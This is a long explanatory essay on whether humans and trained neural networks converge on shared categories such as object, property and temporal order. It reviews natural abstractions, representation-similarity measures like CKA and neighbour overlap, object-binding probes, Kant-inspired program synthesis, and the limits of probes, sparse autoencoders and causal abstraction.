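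The two conditions give no reason to expect learners to share a concept of temporal order. Neither condition changes if we swap X₁ and X₂, so a natural latent between morning and evening does not represent which came first. The conditions also do not constrain what a learner wants. What people value might be a natural latent of their behaviour, which is one reason some researchers hope to use natural latents to direct an AI system towards human values. But a learner could use such a variable only to predict people, as the agent that maximises paperclips might.

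### Temperature for a very small observer

One objection to the gas example is that the summaries that seem natural to us may only reflect our size and our instruments. Physicists treat enormous numbers of exact arrangements of molecules as a single state, which they call *coarse-graining*, and the laws that govern the molecules do not determine how to group the arrangements. Even the growth of entropy depends on this grouping. The entropy of an isolated gas stays constant if a physicist calculates it from the exact probabilities of the arrangements, and it grows only if the physicist coarse-grains them first.

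Natural latents answer part of this objection. The two conditions do not presuppose any grouping of the molecules' arrangements, and they do not depend on the units or coordinates in which a learner records the data. But Wentworth and Lorell assume that both learners divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, so the observer's choice still matters there. A learner can work out the temperature from a chunk of gas only if the chunk contains many molecules. For a simple gas such as helium, an estimate from the speeds of N molecules has a typical error of √(2/(3N)) times the absolute temperature. In a room at 20 degrees Celsius, that is about 240 degrees for one molecule and a quarter of a degree for a million. Similarly, 500 flips of the coin make its bias plain, but a single flip leaves 0.88 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the bias.

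A learner that could only compare one molecule with another would have no natural latent corresponding to temperature. But large chunks of a gas do reveal its temperature, and any learner that examined them could discover this. Which latents are natural therefore depends on scale, which is less damaging to the idea that different learners might arrive at the same categories than if it were a matter of choice.

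How much the scale matters depends on whether learners can change it. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, as Wentworth has pointed out, but they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. The same could happen to a learner that began with single molecules. However, the starting point could make a large difference to the category of object. A vase clearly lasts for a learner that works in metres and seconds, but a learner that sampled the world once every million years would have little reason to represent vases.

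### Different goals on the same grid

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when learners form the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the learners are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, and a spider would not form the concept of Bulgaria from lectures on Bulgarian history. If we exclude all such counterexamples by requiring similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, the hypothesis that different learners form the same concepts gets closer to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

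The essay illustrates the last two requirements with a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. A program moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel it is on. It scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. With enough memory, the program can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. If it has to be short, it will do better to distinguish the top half from the bottom half. If the points instead go to white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square, a short program will distinguish the rim from the middle rather than the top from the bottom.

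Wentworth replied that a lack of convergence between learners with different goals and limits would count against his hypothesis if the learners had fairly general abilities. In his view, every environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and a limited agent uses only some of them. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but if two people do have one, their concepts won't be slightly different, because no other natural abstraction is that similar. Another reader proposed putting both programs on the same grid, where each would have to learn about the other's regions to predict its moves.

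The short programs in this game differ in how they treat regions, but both apply a single test to every square in turn, checking whether the pixel under the cursor has the wrong colour. The program with 36 separate rules does not need to represent what those rules have in common. Pressure to keep programs short therefore favours the category of property under either way of scoring, while the goal determines which properties are worth representing.

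The discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives a more general reason why goals matter. Learners with different goals can share a summary that loses nothing, but when even the best summary is too large to store, what each learner leaves out depends on its goals. One reader gives the example of traditional Pacific navigators, who followed a voyage by tracking how a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, moved relative to the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators found Western charts extremely hard to understand. Yet both methods involve islands, their positions and a journey with earlier and later stages.

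### Sharks, dolphins and squid

A rival explanation for why learners agree comes from biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors, but they look alike because each had to move fast through water without wasting energy. Biologists call this *convergent evolution*. The resemblance also depends on the spine that all three share. Squid, which hunt in the same water but have no spine, have a completely different shape.

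*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) applies this idea to concepts. It predicts that learners with similar data, pressures and goals will form similar concepts, but that the similarity may disappear when their design or training changes. Design matters even for ordinary visual concepts. When Fort and colleagues trained image classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, the classifiers' categories came much closer to human ones.

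According to the hypothesis, nearly all learners benefit from short descriptions because computation always uses resources. An exact description of an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but for many purposes a learner needs only a handful, such as its position and momentum. The essay therefore predicts that the notion of a body in space will recur very widely, in animal brains, vision models and even the programs that compress video. Video compression also suggests a limit. These programs commonly save space by recording how a block of pixels moves from one frame to the next, but a block may contain half a vase and part of the wall behind it. Compression favours units that move together, which people would not always count as objects.

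The more of their environment two learners share, the more their categories should agree. According to the essay, aliens in our universe should have arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects and causes, because the same physics applies to them. If they were also about our size, they would probably distinguish solids from liquids and recognise containers and paths. Only aliens that studied the Earth or learned from human data would be likely to have concepts of money and promises. On this account, the categories of object and temporal order would be common because things persist and causes have effects everywhere. The category of property would be common because short descriptions reuse the same terms.

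Agreement between learners with similar designs and similar data fits this hypothesis as well as it fits Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. Only agreement between very different learners would favour Wentworth's. According to a reply to the essay, the two hypotheses may not differ much, because Wentworth's requires only that learners be under pressure to predict well and use few resources, as nearly all are. The reply concedes that if learners had to share much more than that before they agreed, Wentworth's hypothesis would lose the strength that makes it interesting.

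The difference between the two hypotheses matters most for value. The reader who wrote that reply guesses that "good", as people understand it, is not a natural abstraction. Another reader suggests that humans converge on moral ideas because they are social primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might not share those ideas. A third objects that this explains moral instincts but not moral concepts, since people have concepts of both selfishness and altruism without being wholly selfish or wholly altruistic.

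Different learners can arrive at the same concept independently only to the extent that it depends on the thing it describes rather than on its users' history. One reader of Wentworth's proposal thought this was more plausible for "tree" than for "justice". Some of what people mean by justice may reflect general facts about bargaining, which any group of agents could discover if they had to divide things among themselves. The rest probably depends on instincts that evolved in humans, which a robot that dealt only with vases would have no reason to develop.

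## What comparisons of trained networks show

Wentworth's hypothesis and its biological rival both predict that trained networks will resemble one another in some respects. Researchers can check this by giving two networks the same inputs and comparing how each network relates those inputs to one another. If each network's activations for a vase are similar to its activations for a jug, the networks match on that pair, even if the activations themselves differ between networks. Researchers cannot compare the activations number by number, because one network may have 768 activations at the relevant stage and another 4,096, and the third number in one list does not correspond to the third number in the other.

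### Neighbours and overall arrangement

Suppose we put six pictures into two networks, A and B, that have one activation each. In each network, every picture then has a position on a line, and we can find which other picture is closest to it.

| Picture | Position in A | Nearest in A | Position in B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0 | jug | 5 | jug |
| Jug | 1 | vase | 8 | car |
| Dog | 5 | cat | 0 | cat |
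| Cat | 6 | dog | 1 | dog |
| Car | 10 | bus | 10 | bus |
| Bus | 11 | car | 11 | car |

The networks agree on the nearest neighbour of every picture except the jug, so their *neighbour overlap* is 5/6, or 0.83. With larger collections, researchers usually take the k nearest neighbours of each picture, often ten, and average the fraction that the networks share. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the neighbours of picture i in the two networks and there are n pictures, then

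overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, because each of the other n − 1 pictures has that chance of being among B's k neighbours. Here that is 1/5, or 0.2.

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, is a global score that depends on the similarities between all pairs of pictures. Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' activations, with a row for each picture and the average of each column subtracted. Then

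CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. For networks with one activation each, it is the square of the ordinary correlation, which in this case is only 0.17. Random positions would also average 0.2 on this measure, so A and B agree well about which pictures are closest and no better than chance about the overall arrangement. A puts the crockery at one end and the animals in the middle, and B does the reverse.

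### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its revision

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that what we perceive is a shadow of something more real. They gave photographs to vision networks and the matching captions to language models, then compared which items each network represented as most similar. The more capable language models matched the vision networks more closely. Pixels and words have no common format, so a natural explanation for the match is that both describe the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reasoning that networks converge because each further task rules out some representations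 and because large networks tend towards simple solutions. Minsky made similar arguments from economy and sparseness.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a network's size can raise its similarity scores even when it has nothing in common with the other network. One cause is width, the number of activations. If two networks each produce d activations of random noise for each of n pictures, their average CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 pictures, that is 0.2 if d is 256 and 0.8 if d is 4,096. The chance level for neighbour overlap does not depend on width. With ten neighbours and the same number of pictures, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

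The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. With more pairs, the highest score tends to be higher by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues used a permutation test.

1. Compute the score for the true pairs of photographs and captions, including the search for the best layers.
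2. Shuffle the captions, so that photographs no longer go with their own captions, and repeat the whole calculation, again including the search. Do this many times, for example 200.
3. Take as the threshold τ the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled calculations exceed.
4. Replace the true score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, and a perfect score stays at 1.

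Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. Before the correction, CKA rose steeply with the language model's capability (a correlation of 0.86). Afterwards, that correlation fell to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As capability rose, the networks became more alike in which images they represented as close together, but not in how close. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge only on local relations of this kind.

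The trend in neighbour overlap is clear, but the overlap is small. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared vision networks with language models on sets of captioned images. With 256 images, a typical pair of models shared 9.1 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 3.9 per cent expected by chance. With 16,384 images, it shared 0.85 per cent, compared with 0.06 per cent by chance. A larger collection puts more images close to any given one, so two models are less likely to pick the same ten. The overlap stays roughly constant if the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion to the collection.

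### Whether the correction removes too much

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the permutation test can itself make global agreement disappear, because the highest true score and the highest chance score may come from different layers. Suppose a small language model's best match with a vision network scores 0.50 and the threshold is 0.20. The corrected score is 0.30/0.80, or 0.38. A larger model's best match scores 0.60, but high chance scores in another of its layers raise the threshold to 0.45, so the corrected score is 0.15/0.55, or 0.27. The corrected score is lower for the larger model even though its best-matched layers agree more closely.

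Something similar happened in LLaMA-1, a family of language models. Shi and colleagues measured how consistently CKA rises with model size, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correction changed this trend from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia, another family. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they studied. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1, too few for a reliable trend, but their results leave open whether networks also converge globally.

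The trend in neighbour overlap also depends on such choices. In the BLOOMZ family, the trend at the halfway layers was 0.84 when Shi and colleagues trimmed extreme activations beforehand, as Huh's group had done, and −0.92 when they did not.

Others have looked for global agreement that does not depend on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the images in each network into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counted the links that two trees shared. The count rose with capability even after the permutation test. But every such tree links each image to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the shared ones. Most of the apparently global agreement was therefore, again, agreement about nearest neighbours.

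### Agreement without learning

A different doubt comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026), which compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The trained models were less similar to one another than models of the same designs with random weights. Their average CKA was 0.612, against 0.864 for the untrained models, and their neighbour overlap was 0.435, against 0.592.

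Random weights scramble an input in a fixed way, so similar texts often still get similar activations. Agreement between untrained models about which texts are alike can therefore come from the texts themselves and the models' similar designs. The permutation test does not detect this because the agreement is real, whatever its origin. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the same trained models scored between 0.83 and 0.90 on groups of the same problems, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.612. The finding matters less for photographs and captions, because an untrained vision network has hardly any way to reflect what a caption means. Agreement between images and text is therefore better evidence of learning.

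Usama and Chang also found that trained models' representations were more similar on problems that most of the models got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). If the similarity arose because each model represented the world correctly, one would expect it to be higher on the solved problems. In mathematics it was, perhaps because arithmetic allows fewer ways to reach a correct answer.

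Comparisons with the human brain need the same controls. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. Most of the studies tested how well a model's activations predict the scans, and several found that larger models predict them better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the advantage of size shrank or reversed.

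### What shared neighbours leave open

Even perfect neighbour overlap would be little evidence of whether networks use the categories of object and property. A network that represents objects with properties would distinguish a photograph of a blue vase beside a white jug from one of a white vase beside a blue jug. A network that records only how much blue, white, vase shape and jug shape a photograph contains would have the same activations for both. Few collections of photographs include such swapped pairs, so on an ordinary collection the two networks could give each photograph almost the same neighbours. The second network would have something like a feature-placing scheme, in that it would register blueness without assigning it to an object.

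Agreement between networks also doesn't settle what their activations stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a pattern appears whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The pattern might stand for dogs, in which case the system is wrong about the horse, or for anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse, in which case it is right both times. The same pattern in a second network is equally ambiguous. Landau and Keren suggest studying what the rest of the network does with the pattern.

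An argument that the agreement does involve one of our categories comes from Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They propose that a network represents an input by adding up a few directions in its space of activations, one for each attribute the input has:

f(X) ≈ M₁A₁ + M₂A₂ + … .

Here each A is the direction for an attribute and each M is the weight the network gives that attribute. An input has the same attributes in every network, but the directions and weights differ. Two inputs that share many attributes will therefore be close together in any good network, though the exact distances vary. This would explain why agreement on neighbours survives the permutation test better than CKA does. As evidence, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features, to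 extract attributes from many networks. The extracted attributes often agreed across networks better than the original activations did.

If the theory is right, networks share something like the category of property. But the "objects" in the theory are whole inputs, such as a word or a photograph. The theory does not require a network to divide a photograph of a vase and a jug into two objects.

### Patches of the same object

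More direct evidence comes from *vision transformers*, networks that cut a photograph into a grid of square patches and compute a list of activations for each patch. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether these activations reveal which patches belong to the same object. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that receives the activations of two patches and leaves the network itself unchanged. If x and y are the two lists of activations, the probe computes

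σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time.

| Network | What it learned to do | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give matching outputs for different views of one photograph | 90.2% |
| Supervised network | Name the main thing in a photograph | 84.2% |
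| CLIP | Match photographs with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in missing patches | 76.3% |

The probe outperformed one that used only the kind of thing each patch showed, so the network's activations help to distinguish even two identical cars. Removing this information worsened the network's performance, which suggests that the network uses it.

The weak result for MAE counts against the idea that any system that learns efficiently from photographs will represent objects. MAE also has to represent photographs efficiently, and it predicts missing parts of a scene, yet the probe found little sign that it groups patches by object. DINOv2's training favours whatever stays constant between two views of a photograph, which is often an object.

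Even in DINOv2, the grouping only partly resembles the human concept of an object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that a similar probe recognised two patches as belonging together 97.5 per cent of the time when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6 per cent of the time when it covered 64 or more. The reason is distance. The probability that the probe groups two patches of one object is approximately

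P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance between them. On one set of photographs, using the newer DINOv3, it fell from 0.69 for the closest patches to 0.44 for those more than fifteen patches apart. The constant c, which distance does not reduce, seems to reflect the kind of thing a patch shows. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds.

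People recognize the two ends of a long sofa as one object as easily as they do the two ends of a cup. Singal interprets the network's signal as reflecting local coherence and, more weakly, the kind of object. A household robot that relied on this signal might confuse two similar vases standing side by side.

Language models have to connect properties with their owners in a different way. Li and colleagues describe earlier work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that language models link "lives in Shanghai" to "Alice" with a code added to the activations. Researchers can redirect the link by editing the code. A tally of features could not record who lives where, so this is good evidence that language models assign properties to particular subjects. However, they learned to do so from human sentences.

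### Objects out of sight

Researchers use video to test whether a network treats objects as persisting, because a photograph cannot show persistence. Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) adapted the method that psychologists use with infants. They gave pairs of clips to V-JEPA, a network that learns to predict the hidden parts of videos. One clip in each pair was physically impossible, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. The impossible clip departed further from the network's predictions in 98 per cent of pairs on one set of tests, IntPhys, and in 66 and 62 per cent on two others, against a chance level of 50 per cent.

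A network can pass some of these tests by reacting when an expected object fails to reappear, without keeping a stable record of the object while it is hidden. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tests for such a record with pairs of scenes that differ only inside a hidden region, such as a closed hand that either does or does not hold a coin. The network receives what is visible and predicts the hidden part, and the test compares this prediction with the network's own representations of the alternatives. Guessing would be right half the time. The test also includes an object that never appeared, to detect a network that favours one answer regardless of what it was shown. The paper treats following an object in view and retaining it when it is out of sight as separate abilities.

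Neither ability amounts to a grasp of numerical sameness, since a network might not distinguish the coin that went into the hand from a copy. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks for video generators had no dedicated test of inferences about an object's identity.

### Before and after in the activations

In language models, researchers have looked for temporal order by changing the activations and watching the answers. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that in each of two models, one component had activations that tracked when a passage had occurred in a long text. If h is the component's list of activations and w is the direction that tracks order, scaled to length 1, then

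h − (h·w)w

is the same list with the information about order removed. Removing it when the models recalled the passages lowered their performance by 10 to 15 per cent, to near chance. The models therefore used the information, though they cannot have been much better than chance to begin with. But the order in question was that of passages in a text, not of the events they describe.

Recordings avoid that difficulty, because the events occur in the order they are heard. *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of ten-second recordings that contain the same two sounds in opposite orders, such as a dog barking before or after a knock at a door. A model is given the first recording and must answer whether the bark came before or after the knock. The experimenters replace some of its activations with those from the second recording and measure whether its answer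 moves from "before" towards "after". They found information about order attached to the names of the sounds in the model's middle layers. Replacing activations at the words "before or after" in the question had almost no effect. This is fairly direct evidence that a network represents one event as earlier than another, but the model had learned the words for that relation from people.

Information about time can also be present in a network without affecting its output. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) studied language models' representations of how near or distant a time is. The components whose activations best revealed this information were almost entirely different from those that influenced the model's behaviour, so a probe alone would have picked out the wrong ones.

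*World models* may be relevant to the question of time because they predict how a scene will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained the same kind of predictor on top of several vision networks in five simulated environments, including mazes and a task of pushing a block. Predictors attached to different transformers came to share more neighbours during training. One attached to ResNet, an older design, did not, and it performed much worse, succeeding at the pushing task 26 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the best predictor. However, the researchers gave every predictor its images in order, together with the actions, and the shared neighbours do not show how any predictor represents that order.

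### The odd one out

Other researchers have compared models' judgments about objects directly with people's. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues used names and pictures of 1,854 everyday objects, such as tools, animals and foods, and asked models to pick the odd one out of three. They collected 4.7 million answers from a language model and as many from a *multimodal* model, which also takes images. There are about a billion possible sets of three.

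The researchers then looked for a short list of numbers, or dimensions, for each object that would predict the models' answers. Sixty-six dimensions were enough, and most had a recognisable meaning, such as how much an object has to do with animals or food. The same method gives similar dimensions when applied to people's answers, and the models' dimensions helped predict activity in parts of the brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

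The dimensions are properties that many objects share, so the study is evidence that the models and people agree about which properties matter. It could not show whether the models divide a scene into objects, because each question already presented three separate objects. Both models had also learned from large amounts of human writing, in which people often compare tools with tools and animals with animals.

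### A machine built to Kant's plan

All these networks acquired whatever categories they have in training. Richard Evans instead wrote Kant's conditions for experience into a program, described in *The Apperception Engine* (Evans 2022). Given a series of sensor readings, the program constructs a theory of a world that could have produced them. The program has six basic relations. Three connect things and their attributes: one thing is *in* another, one attribute is *less than* another, and an attribute *belongs to* a thing. The other three connect the resulting facts, which can *follow* one another, be *simultaneous* or be *incompatible*.

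The theory must also meet four kinds of *unity condition*.

- All the things and attributes must form one connected whole, with some space that contains every object.
- General judgments must support the connections between facts. If the vase is intact and then broken, the theory needs a rule that covers the change, for example that an intact vase that falls is broken at the next moment. This is Kant's argument about the ship turned into a line of code.
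- Each judgment must in turn correspond to something in the readings or in what the program has added to them.
- Every concept must be one of a set of exclusive alternatives, as "intact" and "broken" are.

In *Making Sense of Sensory Input* (2021), Evans and several co-authors reported that the program matched human performance on number and letter sequences from intelligence tests and did much better than ordinary neural networks on a range of small tasks. Evans credits the unity conditions for the program's ability to learn from very little data.

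This success is evidence that Kant's conditions can help a machine make sense of its input. It cannot show that they are necessary, because that would require every machine without them to fail. If the program stopped working when Evans removed a condition, that would show only that this program relied on it. The category of object is also built into the program's input, a list of facts such as "this sensor has this brightness". Each fact already assigns an attribute to a thing, so the program is never tested without the distinction between things and attributes.

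Evans argues that the six relations are a minimal set from which one can construct space and time, but a minimal set need not be the only one. In logic, for example, "not" and "and" together can define every other connective, and neither can alone, but the same is true of "not" and "or".

### Data made by people

The networks that learned without Kant's conditions had another source of human categories in their training data. In *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 about ordinary things, such as the difference between a monkey and a hammer. Its answers consistently distinguished objects from occurrences and concrete things from abstract ones, and they classed values as abstract. They were inconsistent about details, such as whether a national flag is partly abstract. Köhler and Neuhaus saw these categories as distilled from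 those of the millions of people who wrote the training texts.

Photographs reflect human categories too. People point cameras at things that interest them, put those things near the middle and keep them in focus. DINOv2 learned without labels, but its developers selected its photographs partly for their similarity to collections that people had sorted by object. Simulated environments also reflect human categories, since programmers usually build them out of separate bodies with positions and properties. When two networks trained on such data agree, both may have picked up those categories from people, and making the networks larger would not rule this out.

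An experiment could remove most of this influence by using data that nobody had written, framed or labelled. Engineers might scatter gas sensors at random over a patch of woodland and record their readings for a year. Networks of several unrelated designs would learn to predict the next readings from the earlier ones, without text, photographs or parts from other networks. Testing an untrained copy of each network would show what its design contributes without training.

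To test whether a network represents objects, the experimenters could use two containers that give off the same scent, one of them nearly empty. They would move the containers around each other within range of the sensors, then wait for one scent to fade. A network that tracked each container could predict where the scent would fade, while one that represented only "scent here and scent there" would do no better than chance between the two places. The experimenters could then look for the internal state that distinguished the containers and check whether the prediction failed without it. To test for temporal order, they could swap activations between recordings of the same events in opposite orders, as in the study of audio models.

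If trained networks of every design passed and their untrained copies failed, neither human data nor a shared design could explain the result, and the case for convergence would be much stronger. If the networks predicted the woodland well but did no better than chance on the containers, then predicting such a place well would not require numerical sameness. The experimenters would still have chosen how often to take readings, and therefore the timescale on which things seem to last. They would also need a different experiment to test for value, because prediction alone gives a network no basis for preferring one reading to another.

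## Whether interpretability methods find categories or impose them

When researchers report that a network represents objects, they have matched some pattern in its activations to a concept of their own. The match may exist because the network divides up the world that way, or because the method would have found such a match in almost any network. The three main methods for identifying concepts in *interpretability* research, which tries to explain what happens inside networks, are probes, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction. Each requires the researcher to decide something in advance.

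### Labels, dictionaries and algorithms

A probe, like the one that compared patches of a photograph, learns to predict labels that a researcher chooses from a network's activations. If the researcher sorts photographs into those with a vase and those without, a probe can show that the activations distinguish the two, but not whether the network groups vases with buckets. A flexible probe can also learn the distinction by combining weak signals that the network never uses. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 that researchers also train the probe on randomly assigned labels, and distrust it if it does nearly as well on those.

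Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, gave their probe much less to go on. In one task, the labels marked only whether a phrase was a named entity, a group that includes people, places, dates and numbers, or some other noun phrase. The probe had 32 unlabelled classes and could answer "yes" by way of any of them:

P(yes | x) = σ(log Σ exp(wᵢ·x)),

where x is the list of activations for the phrase, wᵢ holds the weights for class i, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. Training rewarded the probe for using many classes and for assigning each phrase clearly to one of them. Michael and colleagues then compared the classes with the types that linguists had assigned to the same phrases.

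In the activations of ELMo, an early language model, names of people fell into a class that was mostly their own. In BERT, another early model, they were grouped with countries and nationalities, but dates had a clear class. In both models, small numbers, up to about seven, fell into a different class from large ones. The linguists' labels separated "three" from "third" but not small numbers from large ones, so the division by size probably came from the models. People still chose to look for named entities, though, and wrote all the text from which the models had learned.

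A *sparse autoencoder* does without labels. It turns a list of activations x into a list f of strengths, one for each entry in a dictionary, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = g(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

The function g sets most of the strengths to zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction that one entry adds. Training makes

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

as small as possible, where S(f) is a penalty for using many entries at once. People's concepts come in afterwards, when a researcher reads the texts on which an entry is strong and gives it a name such as "Einstein". But the method assumes from the start that activations are sums of separate directions, only a few of which are present at a time. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary and the weight λ of the penalty.

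*Causal abstraction* tests whether a network carries out an algorithm that a person has already written down. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes L (whether the first pair matches) and R (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether L and R are the same. A researcher can test whether the network computes L as follows.

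1. Give the network a vase, a vase, a jug and a cup. L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no".
2. Give it a vase, a jug, a cup and a cup, for which L is false. Record the part of the activations that supposedly holds L.
3. Run the network on the first four items again, but replace that part of its activations with the recorded one.
4. In the algorithm, L and R would now both be false, so the network's answer should change to "yes".

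The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Networks seldom store a variable in its own separate neurons, so the researcher first uses a reversible function, the *alignment map*, to convert the activations to new coordinates. The researcher then swaps some of these coordinates and converts the result back. Training adjusts the map to make the accuracy as high as possible. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, so they choose both the algorithm and the kind of map that may connect it to the network.

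### Dictionaries that disagree

If a network had a single set of basic features, we might expect a good enough sparse autoencoder to list them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a list, called a dictionary, is complete and whether its entries are indivisible. Most of the tests used eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

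They tested for completeness by *stitching*. They added an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured whether the smaller one now rebuilt the activations more accurately. If the error fell, the smaller dictionary had been missing something, but if it rose, the new entry duplicated information already there and should replace an old entry instead. Entries whose directions were unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error.

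By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary had no counterpart in the smaller one, which had 768 entries. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On texts where that entry was active, the smaller dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary had therefore left out some information altogether.

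Larger dictionaries merge entries as well as adding them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe every coloured shape, but it needs two entries at once for a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one. The penalty on using many entries at once therefore favours the nine-entry dictionary, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

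Leask and colleagues tested whether real entries were combinations of this kind by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in the first one's dictionary. It was trained to rebuild each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so an entry may contain more than these parts.

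The example of colours and shapes also shows why a dictionary is weak evidence about objects and properties. A dictionary with one entry for "blue square" can describe the same activations just as well as a dictionary with separate entries for "blue" and "square". Neither shows whether the network assigns both properties to one thing.

Dictionaries of the same size also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the model, the data and the data order the same, and changed only the autoencoder's random starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize total similarity, once by comparing the weights that detect each entry and once by comparing the weights that rebuild it. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison. For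 Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of 32,768 entries shared 42 per cent of their entries. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared 30 per cent.

The disagreement persisted with nine random starts on the Pythia model, where about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these entries were meaningful, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased the overlap between dictionaries, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Earlier researchers had found more than 90 per cent agreement with smaller dictionaries and an older kind of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features that the model actually uses.

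### Why an algorithm can match a network that does not use it

Causal abstraction can also impose categories on a network, even though it tests whether a swap changes the network's answer as predicted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can perfectly match a network to any algorithm for its task. The map can therefore perform computation that researchers attribute to the network.

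1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
5. The network already solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. Digital text and images meet the first, and Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice, and large networks usually have more than enough parts to meet the fourth. The fifth restricts the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. This restriction is of little help in comparing categories, because two descriptions of a network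 that use different categories may well agree on every answer.

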